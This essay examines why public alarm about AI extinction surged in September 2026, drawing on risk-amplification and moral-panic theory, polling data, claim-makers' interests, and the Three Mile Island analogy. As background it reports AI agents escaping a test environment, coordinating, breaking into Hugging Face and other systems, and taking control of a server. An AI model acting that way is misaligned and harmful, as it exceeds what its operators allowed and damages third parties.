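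The psychologist Paul Slovic, the best-known defender of public judgement about risk, also disagrees about what to measure. Experts mostly count expected deaths and illnesses, while other people also care whether the victims chose the risk, whether it falls on children, and whether the people in charge can be trusted. By those standards, the residents had good reason to be angry even if few of them became ill. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good when they draw attention to a neglected danger.

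Researchers could examine the people who had lived at Love Canal, but they can't do that for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A mistaken belief about AI, whether alarming or reassuring, could therefore last a long time before evidence corrected it.

### Small accidents as signals

Slovic also joined Roger Kasperson and colleagues in writing *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), the standard account of how institutions enlarge or shrink the perceived size of a hazard. It describes information about an event as a signal that passes through "stations": scientists, companies, reporters, campaigners, government agencies and families. People at each station can strengthen or weaken the signal. They then act on what they have heard, for example by suing, refusing to buy a product or demanding new rules. The effects of these responses spread to people and firms that had nothing to do with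 the event.

The Hugging Face attack followed this pattern fairly closely. The direct damage was small, but OpenAI suspended some of its training and Anthropic searched its records. Kasperson and colleagues were equally interested in the opposite case, in which people take a serious hazard lightly. Their examples included smoking, car accidents and radon gas in homes.

Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that a small accident can have large effects if it has high "signal value", meaning that it seems to reveal a lot about accidents still to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm outside the families affected, because everybody knows roughly how dangerous trains are. A minor accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, can look like a sign that nobody understands or controls the technology.

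Arithmetic supports him up to a point. If a railway has had 1,000 crashes in ten million journeys, one more raises the measured accident rate by 0.1 per cent. If engineers have seen one accident in the first 1,000 trials of a new machine, a second doubles the rate. A reasonable person should therefore revise their estimate of the risk more after an accident with a new technology than after one with a familiar technology, even if the accident does less harm.

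By this reasoning, people were right to pay more attention to the July attack than its damage alone deserved, because few of them had known that hundreds of agents could leave a test and work together. But the attack was much better evidence about the security of test environments than about whether future agents could kill everyone. Similarly, the failure of a reactor's alarm system is a good reason to doubt its other safety systems, but it doesn't show how many people a meltdown would kill.

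Critics of the framework, including the science policy scholar Arie Rip, have objected that "amplification" implies a correct size for a risk, which society then exaggerates. Often nobody knows the correct size. The framework can also describe almost any outcome after the event, because it labels worry as amplification and a lack of worry as attenuation. It is a useful list of places where a message may change, but nobody could have used it in July to predict that the alarm would peak in September.

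### What the polls asked

Several organisations polled Americans within weeks of Coxon's resignation. Public First, a research firm in London, ran the poll for Politico just after Amodei published his essay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University's poll on 30 September. ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos polled in October, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results.

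| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13 to 15 September; 2,064 adults, online | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
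| ABC, *Washington Post* and Ipsos | 9 to 13 October; adults from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

Quinnipiac's total of 73 per cent "concerned" is compatible with the 33 per cent who told Ipsos that the risk was high. A woman who thinks AI has a one in twenty chance of wiping out humanity can truthfully tell Quinnipiac that she is concerned, since few people would board a plane with those odds. She can also tell Ipsos that she doesn't see a high risk, because she expects humanity to survive. If everyone who sees a high risk is also concerned, about 40 per cent of Americans are concerned but don't see a high risk.

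The wording widens the gap. "Could potentially" is a double hedge, and AI might threaten human survival without ending it. Ipsos also listed extinction alongside hacking and job losses, which may have made it seem remote by comparison. The word "concerned" is ambiguous too, as a contributor to the online discussion *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* noted about a similar YouGov poll question, because it is unclear whether people should allow for how probable they think the outcome is. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely but unimaginably bad could reasonably answer either way.

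The polls' results are much closer for the strongest answers. Quinnipiac found that 38 per cent were very concerned, Public First that 37 per cent called the destruction of humanity almost certain or a significant risk, and Ipsos that 33 per cent saw a high risk. The questions differ, so the results may be close partly by chance. But "about a third" is a better summary of how many Americans take extinction very seriously than any of the larger totals.

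The figure of 17 per cent for "almost certain" needs more caution. Online polls often rely on volunteers, some of whom answer carelessly or as a joke, which inflates the figures for rare and extreme answers. In a 2022 poll of this kind, Pew asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12 per cent of those under 30 said they were.

Other outlets soon gave the Politico result more dramatic headlines. Common Dreams quoted Politico's summary that 63 per cent "say AI could destroy humanity one day", but its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, presented this judgement as a fear. Two days after the poll's release, Landymore (2026) published *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But respondents had rated the risk, not how afraid they were, and the largest group within the 63 per cent called it moderate. When YouGov (2026)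 asked 1,099 Americans that spring to choose words for their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent picked "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned".

Polls can feed a cascade, because readers learn from them what other people think. A reader may conclude that so many people can't all be wrong. But most respondents know nothing about AI agents beyond what they have read or heard, so the result adds almost no evidence about the danger.

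Public First asked the same question on the same days in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and got similar answers. The Ukrainian site Irtafax reports that between 55 and 65 per cent of people in each of the six countries, counting the United States, saw at least a moderate risk. On average, 12 per cent thought humanity's destruction almost certain, compared with 17 per cent of Americans.

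### What people already believed before July

None of those four results shows that anybody changed their mind. To tell a change in belief from a burst of attention, pollsters have to ask the same question before and after it. Our World in Data, a research site that tracks long-term trends, points out that such data on AI are rare because most surveys were done only once.

The most useful series of polls begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which asked 20,810 American adults in April of that year about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov repeated the question in November 2023, the total was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults. A year later it was 36 per cent of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs.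 YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* then compared 2023 with September 2026.

Two other poll series measure general unease about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's March figure.

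| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, before July | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | – | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% | – |
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | – | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |

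Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, more than sampling error can explain. AI systems became more capable over the same period, so concern should have risen if people were responding to the technology, but they seem to have been responding to the public conversation. YouGov's first poll came less than two weeks after the open letter calling for a pause, and by late 2024 such warnings were no longer front-page news. In summer 2025, a year before the Hugging Face attack, YouGov reported that concern had risen again that year. If the alarm of September 2026 follows the same course, much of it could fade within a year or two.

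General unease about AI followed a different course. Pew's figure jumped by 14 points in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and then barely changed for three years. Quinnipiac's figure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, but didn't rise over the summer of break-ins and warnings, perhaps because few people expect an escaped agent to affect their daily lives. Much of the public's turn against AI in this period came before July. Gallup (2026) also reports that Americans' views of AI worsened this year after improving for two years.

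The clearest sign of a real change in belief comes from YouGov, which found that 42 per cent of liberals were concerned about extinction in 2023 and 61 per cent in September 2026. Among conservatives the figure went from 45 to 44 per cent. Unless concern fell sharply among moderates, overall concern was higher than in 2023. The comparison can't show how much of the increase came after July.

A cascade could produce this split between the parties, because people learn mostly from those they trust and seek approval from their own side. President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, which makes it more awkward for his supporters to repeat them. Ipsos found that 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent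 of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that the same share of Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters, 17 per cent, thought destruction almost certain.

Most voters who believe AI is likely to drive humanity extinct do not treat it as a top issue. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, six weeks before the attack. Twenty-seven per cent said that extinction was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters held the belief and did not name AI.

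Those voters already accepted the story's ending. The summer seems to have given them a reason to think about it and a series of events that appeared to lead there. Readership of Wikipedia's article on the subject rose tenfold, far more than any change in belief that the polls can show. A repeat of both questions by the same pollster would show whether more voters now expect extinction or the same ones have begun to treat it as urgent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July, so a third round would also show what changed after the summer.

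### Whether the belief is second-hand

The October Ipsos poll gives some support to the idea that people take their view of AI from one another. Fifty-seven per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society, but only 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally. MarketingProfs describes a similar gap in the 2024 YouGov survey. People know their own dealings with AI directly but mostly learn about other people's from the news and acquaintances, so their view of its effect on society depends more on what others say. They could also be right on both counts, since a student may benefit from a chatbot that is making the school worse.

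Familiarity with AI does not reliably reduce the fear. In 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of people overall. Those who said they knew a great deal may just have read more of the warnings. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August, as were 48 per cent of daily users. But Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that frequent users worried less in a survey by Chapman University.

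### What people fear more

In the October poll, extinction came last of the five risks for which ABC gave figures.

| Risk from the growth of AI | Share who call it high |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first, and was the only item on the list that AI agents had repeatedly done that year. More than twice as many people accepted that part of the catastrophe story as accepted its ending. Some may have been thinking of criminals who use AI, since the item covers them as well as AI agents.

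After a summer of headlines about rogue agents, Quinnipiac asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents doing so. Even so, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents.

People were more worried about jobs than extinction well before the summer. In May, 65 per cent of 2,064 adults told CBS News (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States. In June, Pew found that 71 per cent expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. By October, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that about eight in ten Americans considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too fast.

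When asked what might cause human extinction, people often chose threats other than AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three likely causes. Nuclear war led with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34 and a pandemic with 26. AI also ranked low in several Western countries that YouGov surveyed that month. In another American poll, YouGov asked about technology in general. It found that 41 per cent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, while more than 80 per cent were concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and on privacy.

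The Chapman survey covers fears of every kind, and AI entered its top ten for the first time this year. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, and another world war came second. AI damaging the political process came third, and AI damaging the economy came seventh. Chapman's researchers collected the answers in the spring, so the results, published in October, were not a reaction to the summer's events.

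## Who promotes the story, who disputes it, and do their interests explain it?

Most people hear about the dangers of AI from someone who has a stake in the subject. Sociologists use the term claim-maker for a person or organisation that tries to persuade the public that a condition is a problem. In September 2026 the claim-makers on AI included charities, researchers, chief executives and senators. They had well-funded opponents, and each side accused the other of running a paid campaign.

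### What each group gains and loses

| Group | What it could gain from public alarm | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisations | Donations, book sales, meetings with lawmakers | Credibility, if the disasters they predict don't come |
| Departing researchers | A public platform | Salary, shares they haven't yet earned, old colleagues' goodwill |
| Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic | A reputation for powerful products; rules that rivals can't afford | Customers, release dates, freedom from regulation |
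| Politicians who want regulation | A cause, and expert witnesses for it | Elections, if the industry funds their opponents |
| Politicians who reject it | Industry support for opposing it | The votes of worried supporters |
| Journalists | Readers and exclusives | Trust, if the alarm proves false |
| Critics of the industry | A larger audience for complaints about AI companies | Attention to the harms AI already does |
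| Defenders of fast development, including the leaders of Nvidia and Meta | Little | Sales, investment returns, freedom to release models quickly |

Safety organisations quickly gained attention. Nate Soares, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, went to Washington to see one member of Congress, and about six came through the room, asking questions such as how much time they had. Zvi Mowshowitz relays this account in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, along with a David Shor poll which found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in a week as in the previous year, but still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

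Coxon's warning was useful to some politicians from the first day. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development five days before Coxon resigned, and Sanders cited him in support of it the morning after the resignation. Donald Trump called the fears a hoax. Opinion doesn't split strictly along party lines, though. Vice President JD Vance attacked the companies' proposals for regulation but has also described chatbots' habit of agreeing with their users as "kind of satanic", according to the *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times.

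Opponents of regulation have money too. Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American campaign group that may raise unlimited sums), has spent millions of dollars opposing candidates who tried to regulate AI. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, funded a campaign that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. Both facts come from *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter whose author has a book on AI coming out.

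Critics of the industry also have something to sell. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Ed Zitron (2026) complained that Coxon never mentioned suicides and killings linked to chatbots, or the pollution from gas turbines that power data centres. Zitron sells newsletter subscriptions for $70 a year. That doesn't make his complaint wrong, but anyone who dismisses Soares for selling books would have to dismiss Zitron too.

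### Cohen's model of a moral panic

The standard account of how a society overreacts to a threat comes from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Over a cold Easter weekend in 1964, teenagers scuffled and broke windows in Clacton, a seaside town in eastern England. Some were mods, who rode scooters and dressed smartly, and others were rockers, who rode motorbikes and wore leather. Cohen used the reaction to Clacton and later clashes to describe a panic in five steps:

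1. People come to see an event or a group as a threat to society's values.
2. The press simplifies and exaggerates the threat. Newspapers wrote about Clacton as if an army had invaded, although the damage came to a few hundred pounds. They predicted more violence at the next holiday, and "mod" and "rocker" became words for a hooligan.
3. The public grows anxious.
4. Editors, clergy, politicians and recognised experts condemn the group and propose remedies. Parliament raised the penalties for malicious damage that summer.
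5. The threat fades or drops out of sight, or else gets worse and becomes more visible. New laws may remain long afterwards.

Cohen called the people who lead the condemnation "moral entrepreneurs" and the group they condemn "folk devils". He accepted that mods and rockers had fought, but thought they had behaved much like other young people in the same resorts in earlier years.

The summer of 2026 roughly matches the first four steps. An attack that did little damage drew headlines about "rogue" machines, then public alarm, then calls for new laws. But Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic inverts Cohen's model. In his cases, respectable outsiders raised the alarm about young people with little power, whereas the AI alarm, they say, comes mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and large investors of the companies that make the technology. The folk devil has also changed,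 from a group of people to an imaginary, humanlike version of a commercial product.

They also describe how the companies benefit. A chief executive who says that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful. A debate about future machines also draws attention away from water use, energy prices, working conditions and copyright. And if an "autonomous" agent broke into Hugging Face, people may ask what is wrong with the agent before they ask why OpenAI's security failed.

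This account fits 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction, better than it fits September 2026. A researcher who had left Anthropic started that month's alarm, and Anthropic's chief executive joined in four days later. Other powerful people in the industry, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, argued against a slowdown. Luccioni and LaCroix also play down the attack that started the run of incidents. They write that OpenAI's agents went online to examine datasets hosted on Hugging Face, but omit that the agents took full control of a server.

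The folk devil can also be a company or a group of people. Coxon accused companies of gambling with people's lives. Many who dispute the story attack safety campaigners as a "doomer cult". These campaigners are much closer to Cohen's folk devils because they are a small group with unusual beliefs, though unlike the mods they have rich donors.

The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda distinguished three explanations of a moral panic. An elite may create the panic to distract people from its own failures, an interest group may promote it to advance a cause, or it may grow out of fears the public already had. In September 2026, some suspicious observers said AI companies had created the alarm, and others said a network of nonprofits had. They said less about existing fears, although more than a quarter of American voters had called extinction likely before the Hugging Face attack.

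### Alarm as marketing, or as a way to write the rules

The marketing explanation has a simple structure:

1. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic say publicly that AI systems could escape human control.
2. Only a very capable system could do that, so the warning also advertises the product.
3. Companies preparing to list on the stock market want billions of dollars from investors, who pay more for capable products.
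4. Therefore the leaders raise the alarm, or exaggerate it, to attract investors.

Gabriele Mazzini, who helped draft the European Union's AI Act, made a version of this argument in the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Charter97's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian summary of his article, he found the warnings especially noticeable just before the listings and called for healthy scepticism about them.

A second explanation is that large companies want rules only they can afford. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued this on the *All-In* podcast, and *Follow the Power*, a commentary by Amuse on X that is sympathetic to him, sets out the reasoning. Dario Amodei has asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between the companies, and laws to bind those that refuse. Much of the cost of complying with such rules doesn't depend on a company's size. If compliance costs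 $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $40 billion spends 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 20 per cent. Any rule that required developers to monitor or recall their models would in practice ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their makers can't do either.

People with very different politics make this argument. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, from the American right, calls the goal an "AI cartel". The libertarian magazine Reason published *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), and Matthew Petti argues there that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and more consolidated. Luccioni and LaCroix, who write from the left, say costly rules may favour the largest laboratories, depending on how governments design them.

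But the likely effect of a rule doesn't show why someone proposed it. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support them for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because they sell more when the shops are shut. The Baptists are sincere even though the law helps the bootleggers, and the two groups can support it without ever meeting.

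### What the companies did

The boldest version of the marketing explanation is that the companies staged the news. Drawing on a *New York Post* investigation, Hussain (2026) writes in *Who’s afraid of ‘rogue AI’?* that the chronology suggests a carefully sequenced publicity campaign. But her chronology begins with the victim, Hugging Face, announcing the break-in five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI acknowledged the attack on a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it, and Google disclosed Gemini's break-ins after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Companies that wanted this publicity would hardly have waited for others to raise the incidents first.

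The companies also didn't always choose the most impressive description. OpenAI spoke of a "warning shot", but Anthropic and Meta blamed badly configured tests, which would be an odd choice if they were trying to make their models sound powerful.

Alarm also hurt AI companies. OpenAI suspended some training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. About half the customers of Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, expressed worries about AI in calls during the week of Coxon's thread, and executives at other companies wondered whether frightened employees would refuse to use AI. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the alarm may not have prompted it.

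Some of these costs may be smaller than they look. OpenAI had released newer versions of its held-back model by 19 November, and Anthropic's shares rose when it announced a delay. Investors liked the news, but that doesn't show that Amodei delayed the model to please them. Anthropic also warned of existential risks in a filing. A company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning may owe more to legal requirements than to marketing.

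Mowshowitz has another argument against the marketing explanation. He writes that laboratories discourage staff from talking about extinction and that the most worried feel they have to resign to speak, which would make little sense if their employers wanted the message to spread. However, a company might want its chief executive to deliver a dramatic warning while keeping everyone else quiet. Evan Hubinger is harder to fit into either account because he still worked at Anthropic when he publicly backed Coxon.

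The idea that AI leaders warn of catastrophe to get strict rules that keep out competitors fits OpenAI especially poorly. Its president, Greg Brockman, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against politicians who regulate AI, though OpenAI says it isn't responsible for the group. Some of the warnings are also older than the businesses. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

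A more modest version of the argument still holds. Companies that have to admit a failure can present it in a way that flatters the product. Zitron objects that people describe "poorly-programmed cloud software" as an entity nobody could control, which leaves no one to blame. OpenAI could benefit from the public discussion of how clever its agents were even if it didn't plan the July attack.

### The charge that nonprofits arranged it

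The other suspicious explanation concerns the week of 8 September. Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry said that nonprofits concerned with AI risk had worked with Coxon on his exit to win the regulation they wanted. Each of the five parts of their case has a plausible innocent explanation.

| Claim | Evidence | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon already belonged to the network | A $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a charity of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds AI safety work and has invested in Anthropic | People worried about AI apply for such grants |
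| Someone prepared the announcement | The *Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive about 18 minutes before his thread appeared | Sources often brief a newspaper in advance |
| Campaigners spread it | Three well-known advocates shared the thread within 15 minutes | They follow the subject closely, or he asked them to |
| The campaigners share funders | A fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, recommended $516,000 for one advocate's organisation in 2025 and over $2 million for another's | Donors support people who already agree with them |
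| A public relations firm helped | An email of 9 September in which the firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book Coxon for an interview | The firm may have offered help once the thread had spread |

Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) made an early version of the charge two days after the thread. The email emerged later in an investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. Two people told the publication that the PR firm DEY. was working with Coxon. The firm also represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with the institute that Soares heads. But according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm*, its clients have also included the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of talk about extinction.

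Coxon denies the charge. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on his whistleblowing and "coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." The next day he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had consulted others who had left AI companies for similar reasons, but that the decision was his own. He added that nobody could manufacture such a response. Later he told the *Washington Post* that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help* (2026) rightly objects that Baier had not asked only about the time before the post. If DEY. was already working for Coxon when he spoke to Baier, his answer was misleading at best. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

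There is good evidence that Coxon had help with publicity, but less evidence that anyone else planned his resignation. Sacks suggested that Coxon may have joined Anthropic already intending to leave. Even *Follow the Power* does not rely on this suggestion, saying that a fellowship and a scholarship fit either story. It asks for the messages between Coxon and the newspaper, which would be much better evidence than the timing of posts.

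Organised promotion alone can't explain the size of the response. The thread drew more than 170 million views, and Obsolete argues that if a paid campaign could achieve that, the AI industry would have a much better image. Soares and Yudkowsky's book and Daniel Roher's documentary had also been publicised, with far less effect. The thread may have needed an organised start to spread, but something else must have changed by September, and the summer's break-ins are the obvious candidate.

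Tyler Johnston, of the industry watchdog the Midas Project, directed the same accusation at the accusers. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. All nine spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or to groups such as Leading the Future, though some had no known link to the industry. Johnston admits that the safety groups are well funded too.

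His evidence has the same weakness as the case against Coxon. People who follow a subject for a living react to big news within minutes, and allies often use the same arguments, so a sudden burst of similar posts would appear with or without a plan. Johnston also selected accounts because they promoted the attacks, so his sample can't show how many critics of the safety movement have industry ties. His work with the journalist Taylor Lorenz provides better evidence of deception. According to Obsolete, they connected Build American AI to an X account called "John Doomer", which posted violent threats while posing as an opponent of AI.

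### How much fear is too much?

Most definitions of a moral panic require the public's concern to be out of proportion to the harm. The standard objection comes from the criminologist P. A. J. Waddington, who in 1986 criticized a well-known study by Stuart Hall and colleagues of the British panic over mugging. He argued that although there were robberies to count, Hall and his colleagues couldn't show that people were overreacting because they had never said how much concern would have been right.

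Since nobody can count human extinctions, one could compare public concern with the expected harm, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, gives 800 million expected deaths. A chance of one in a million gives 8,000. The alarm of September 2026 was far too small if the first probability is right, and far too large if the second is, because the hazard would then rank well below road accidents. Anyone who calls the alarm a moral panic has therefore taken a view on the probability, which is the main thing in dispute.

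The word "disproportionate" can still have a meaning that people can check today:

- **Facts.** Someone who overstates how many agents attacked Hugging Face has exaggerated, whatever the future brings.
- **Comparison with other hazards.** Zitron's complaint is of this kind, since chatbots have figured in real deaths and an escaped agent has killed no one so far. But a person may reasonably spend more effort on a hazard that could grow than on one that is worse at present.
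- **Change over time.** Concern that jumps when nothing new has come to light is suspect. Coxon published no internal document, and when *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." For most of the public, however, it was news that people inside the companies held such fears.

### Motive and truth

A person can have a selfish reason to say something true. Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips and would probably lose money in a slowdown, but he might still be right that the doomsday talk is theatrics. Several of Coxon's accusers recognise this. Townhall says that its findings don't necessarily disprove his claims. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls Coxon's fears heartfelt and the campaign around them well orchestrated. It is a separate question whether Coxon was sincere, whether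 he had organised help, and whether AI will kill everyone.

Motive matters when listeners have only the speaker's word. Suppose an executive who profits from alarm would warn of catastrophe 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it weren't. The warning should raise a listener's odds that the danger is real by a factor of only 9/8. Now suppose a researcher who loses by speaking would give the same warning 30% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Her warning should triple the listener's odds. These numbers are invented, but they show why people argue so much about what Coxon gave up.

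Coxon's finances support both readings. He left Anthropic before his shares there vested. He and his supporters can call that a sacrifice, while RedState says it means he has no financial stake. He still holds shares in OpenAI, which could lose value if his warning leads to strict regulation. Even if the warning costs him money, that shows only that he believes it. He had about three years' experience of AI research, and his forecast depends on machines that nobody has built.

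A source's motive matters much less when others can check its claims. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published separate investigations, so readers don't need to trust OpenAI to know that the attack happened. But an interested party can still choose which facts to publish. For example, Anthropic's redactions in METR's November report left outsiders unable to check the report's main finding.

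## Why do some series of incidents become one story when others do not?

Neither organised promotion nor the amount of harm fully explains the alarm of September 2026. Some earlier AI failures did far more damage than the July break-in without starting a story about catastrophe. Similarly, two American nuclear reactors partly melted down, thirteen years apart, and only the second accident became famous.

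### Two meltdowns

On 5 October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, south of Detroit, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the press took little notice. In 1975 the journalist John Fuller gave the accident an alarming name in his book *We Almost Lost Detroit* and accused the industry of deliberately misleading the public.

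On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. Yet the accident took up 40 per cent of evening television news in its first week, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a post from a Stanford research fellowship. In one poll, 36 per cent of respondents believed the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, which a power reactor can't do. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quoted the journalist Henry Fairlie, who had called the accident "an emblem of catastrophe" in the American mind. It also reported that nobody had died and that a review had found no convincing evidence of extra cancers nearby in the following six years.

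The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani looked for an explanation in what the public had already heard. Their 1989 article, which *Media Influence on Nuclear Opinion* summarises, traced how four kinds of media had interpreted nuclear power since 1945. They called each interpretation a package, meaning a central idea and the images, slogans and examples that usually accompany it.

In the 1960s the dominant view of nuclear power was that it meant progress, a triumph of American ingenuity that would end energy shortages. *Three Mile Island and the Ultimate Indivisibility of the Atom* describes how this view made a frightening force seem manageable. A reporter who heard about melted fuel in 1966 therefore had a technical fault to write about but no larger story to put it in. By 1979 reporters had two larger stories, one in which nuclear power was a runaway technology that nobody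 could control any longer, and another in which the industry put profit before safety and hid the facts. Big Think's *Going Nuclear* reports that these became the main ways of interpreting Three Mile Island, and that journalists went on to report construction flaws and bad management at other plants.

The film *The China Syndrome*, about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had also opened only 12 days before the accident, according to On the Media's *Yes Nukes*. The company that ran the plant then behaved much like the one in the film. A spokesman said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and soon afterwards the government's nuclear regulator said that one was possible.

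The two accidents also differed in other ways. Fermi 1 was a small experimental plant, and nobody had to leave home. At Three Mile Island, the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave, and well over 100,000 people did. But physical harm can't explain the difference in fame, because an accident at an army reactor in Idaho killed three men in 1961 and attracted much less attention.

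A package can also exist for years without persuading many people. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, a thesis on anti-nuclear rhetoric, identifies four successive packages over 34 years, starting with "Pandora's Box". Opponents had a story well before the Fermi accident, but it rarely appeared in the news. In 1979, *Time* magazine wrote that their complaints about plant safety "had lacked credibility" until the accident at Three Mile Island.

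Support for nuclear power had begun to fall before the Three Mile Island accident. In Harris polls, supporters once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by only two to one in October 1978, according to Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*. Right after the accident, supporters and opponents were about equal in number. Support recovered briefly a few months later but soon fell again, partly because an official report on the accident set off a second wave of coverage. METR's August 2026 report similarly brought the Hugging Face attack back into the news.

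### Competing for attention

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a widely noticed event that moves an issue onto the political agenda. Under Thomas Birkland's definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time.

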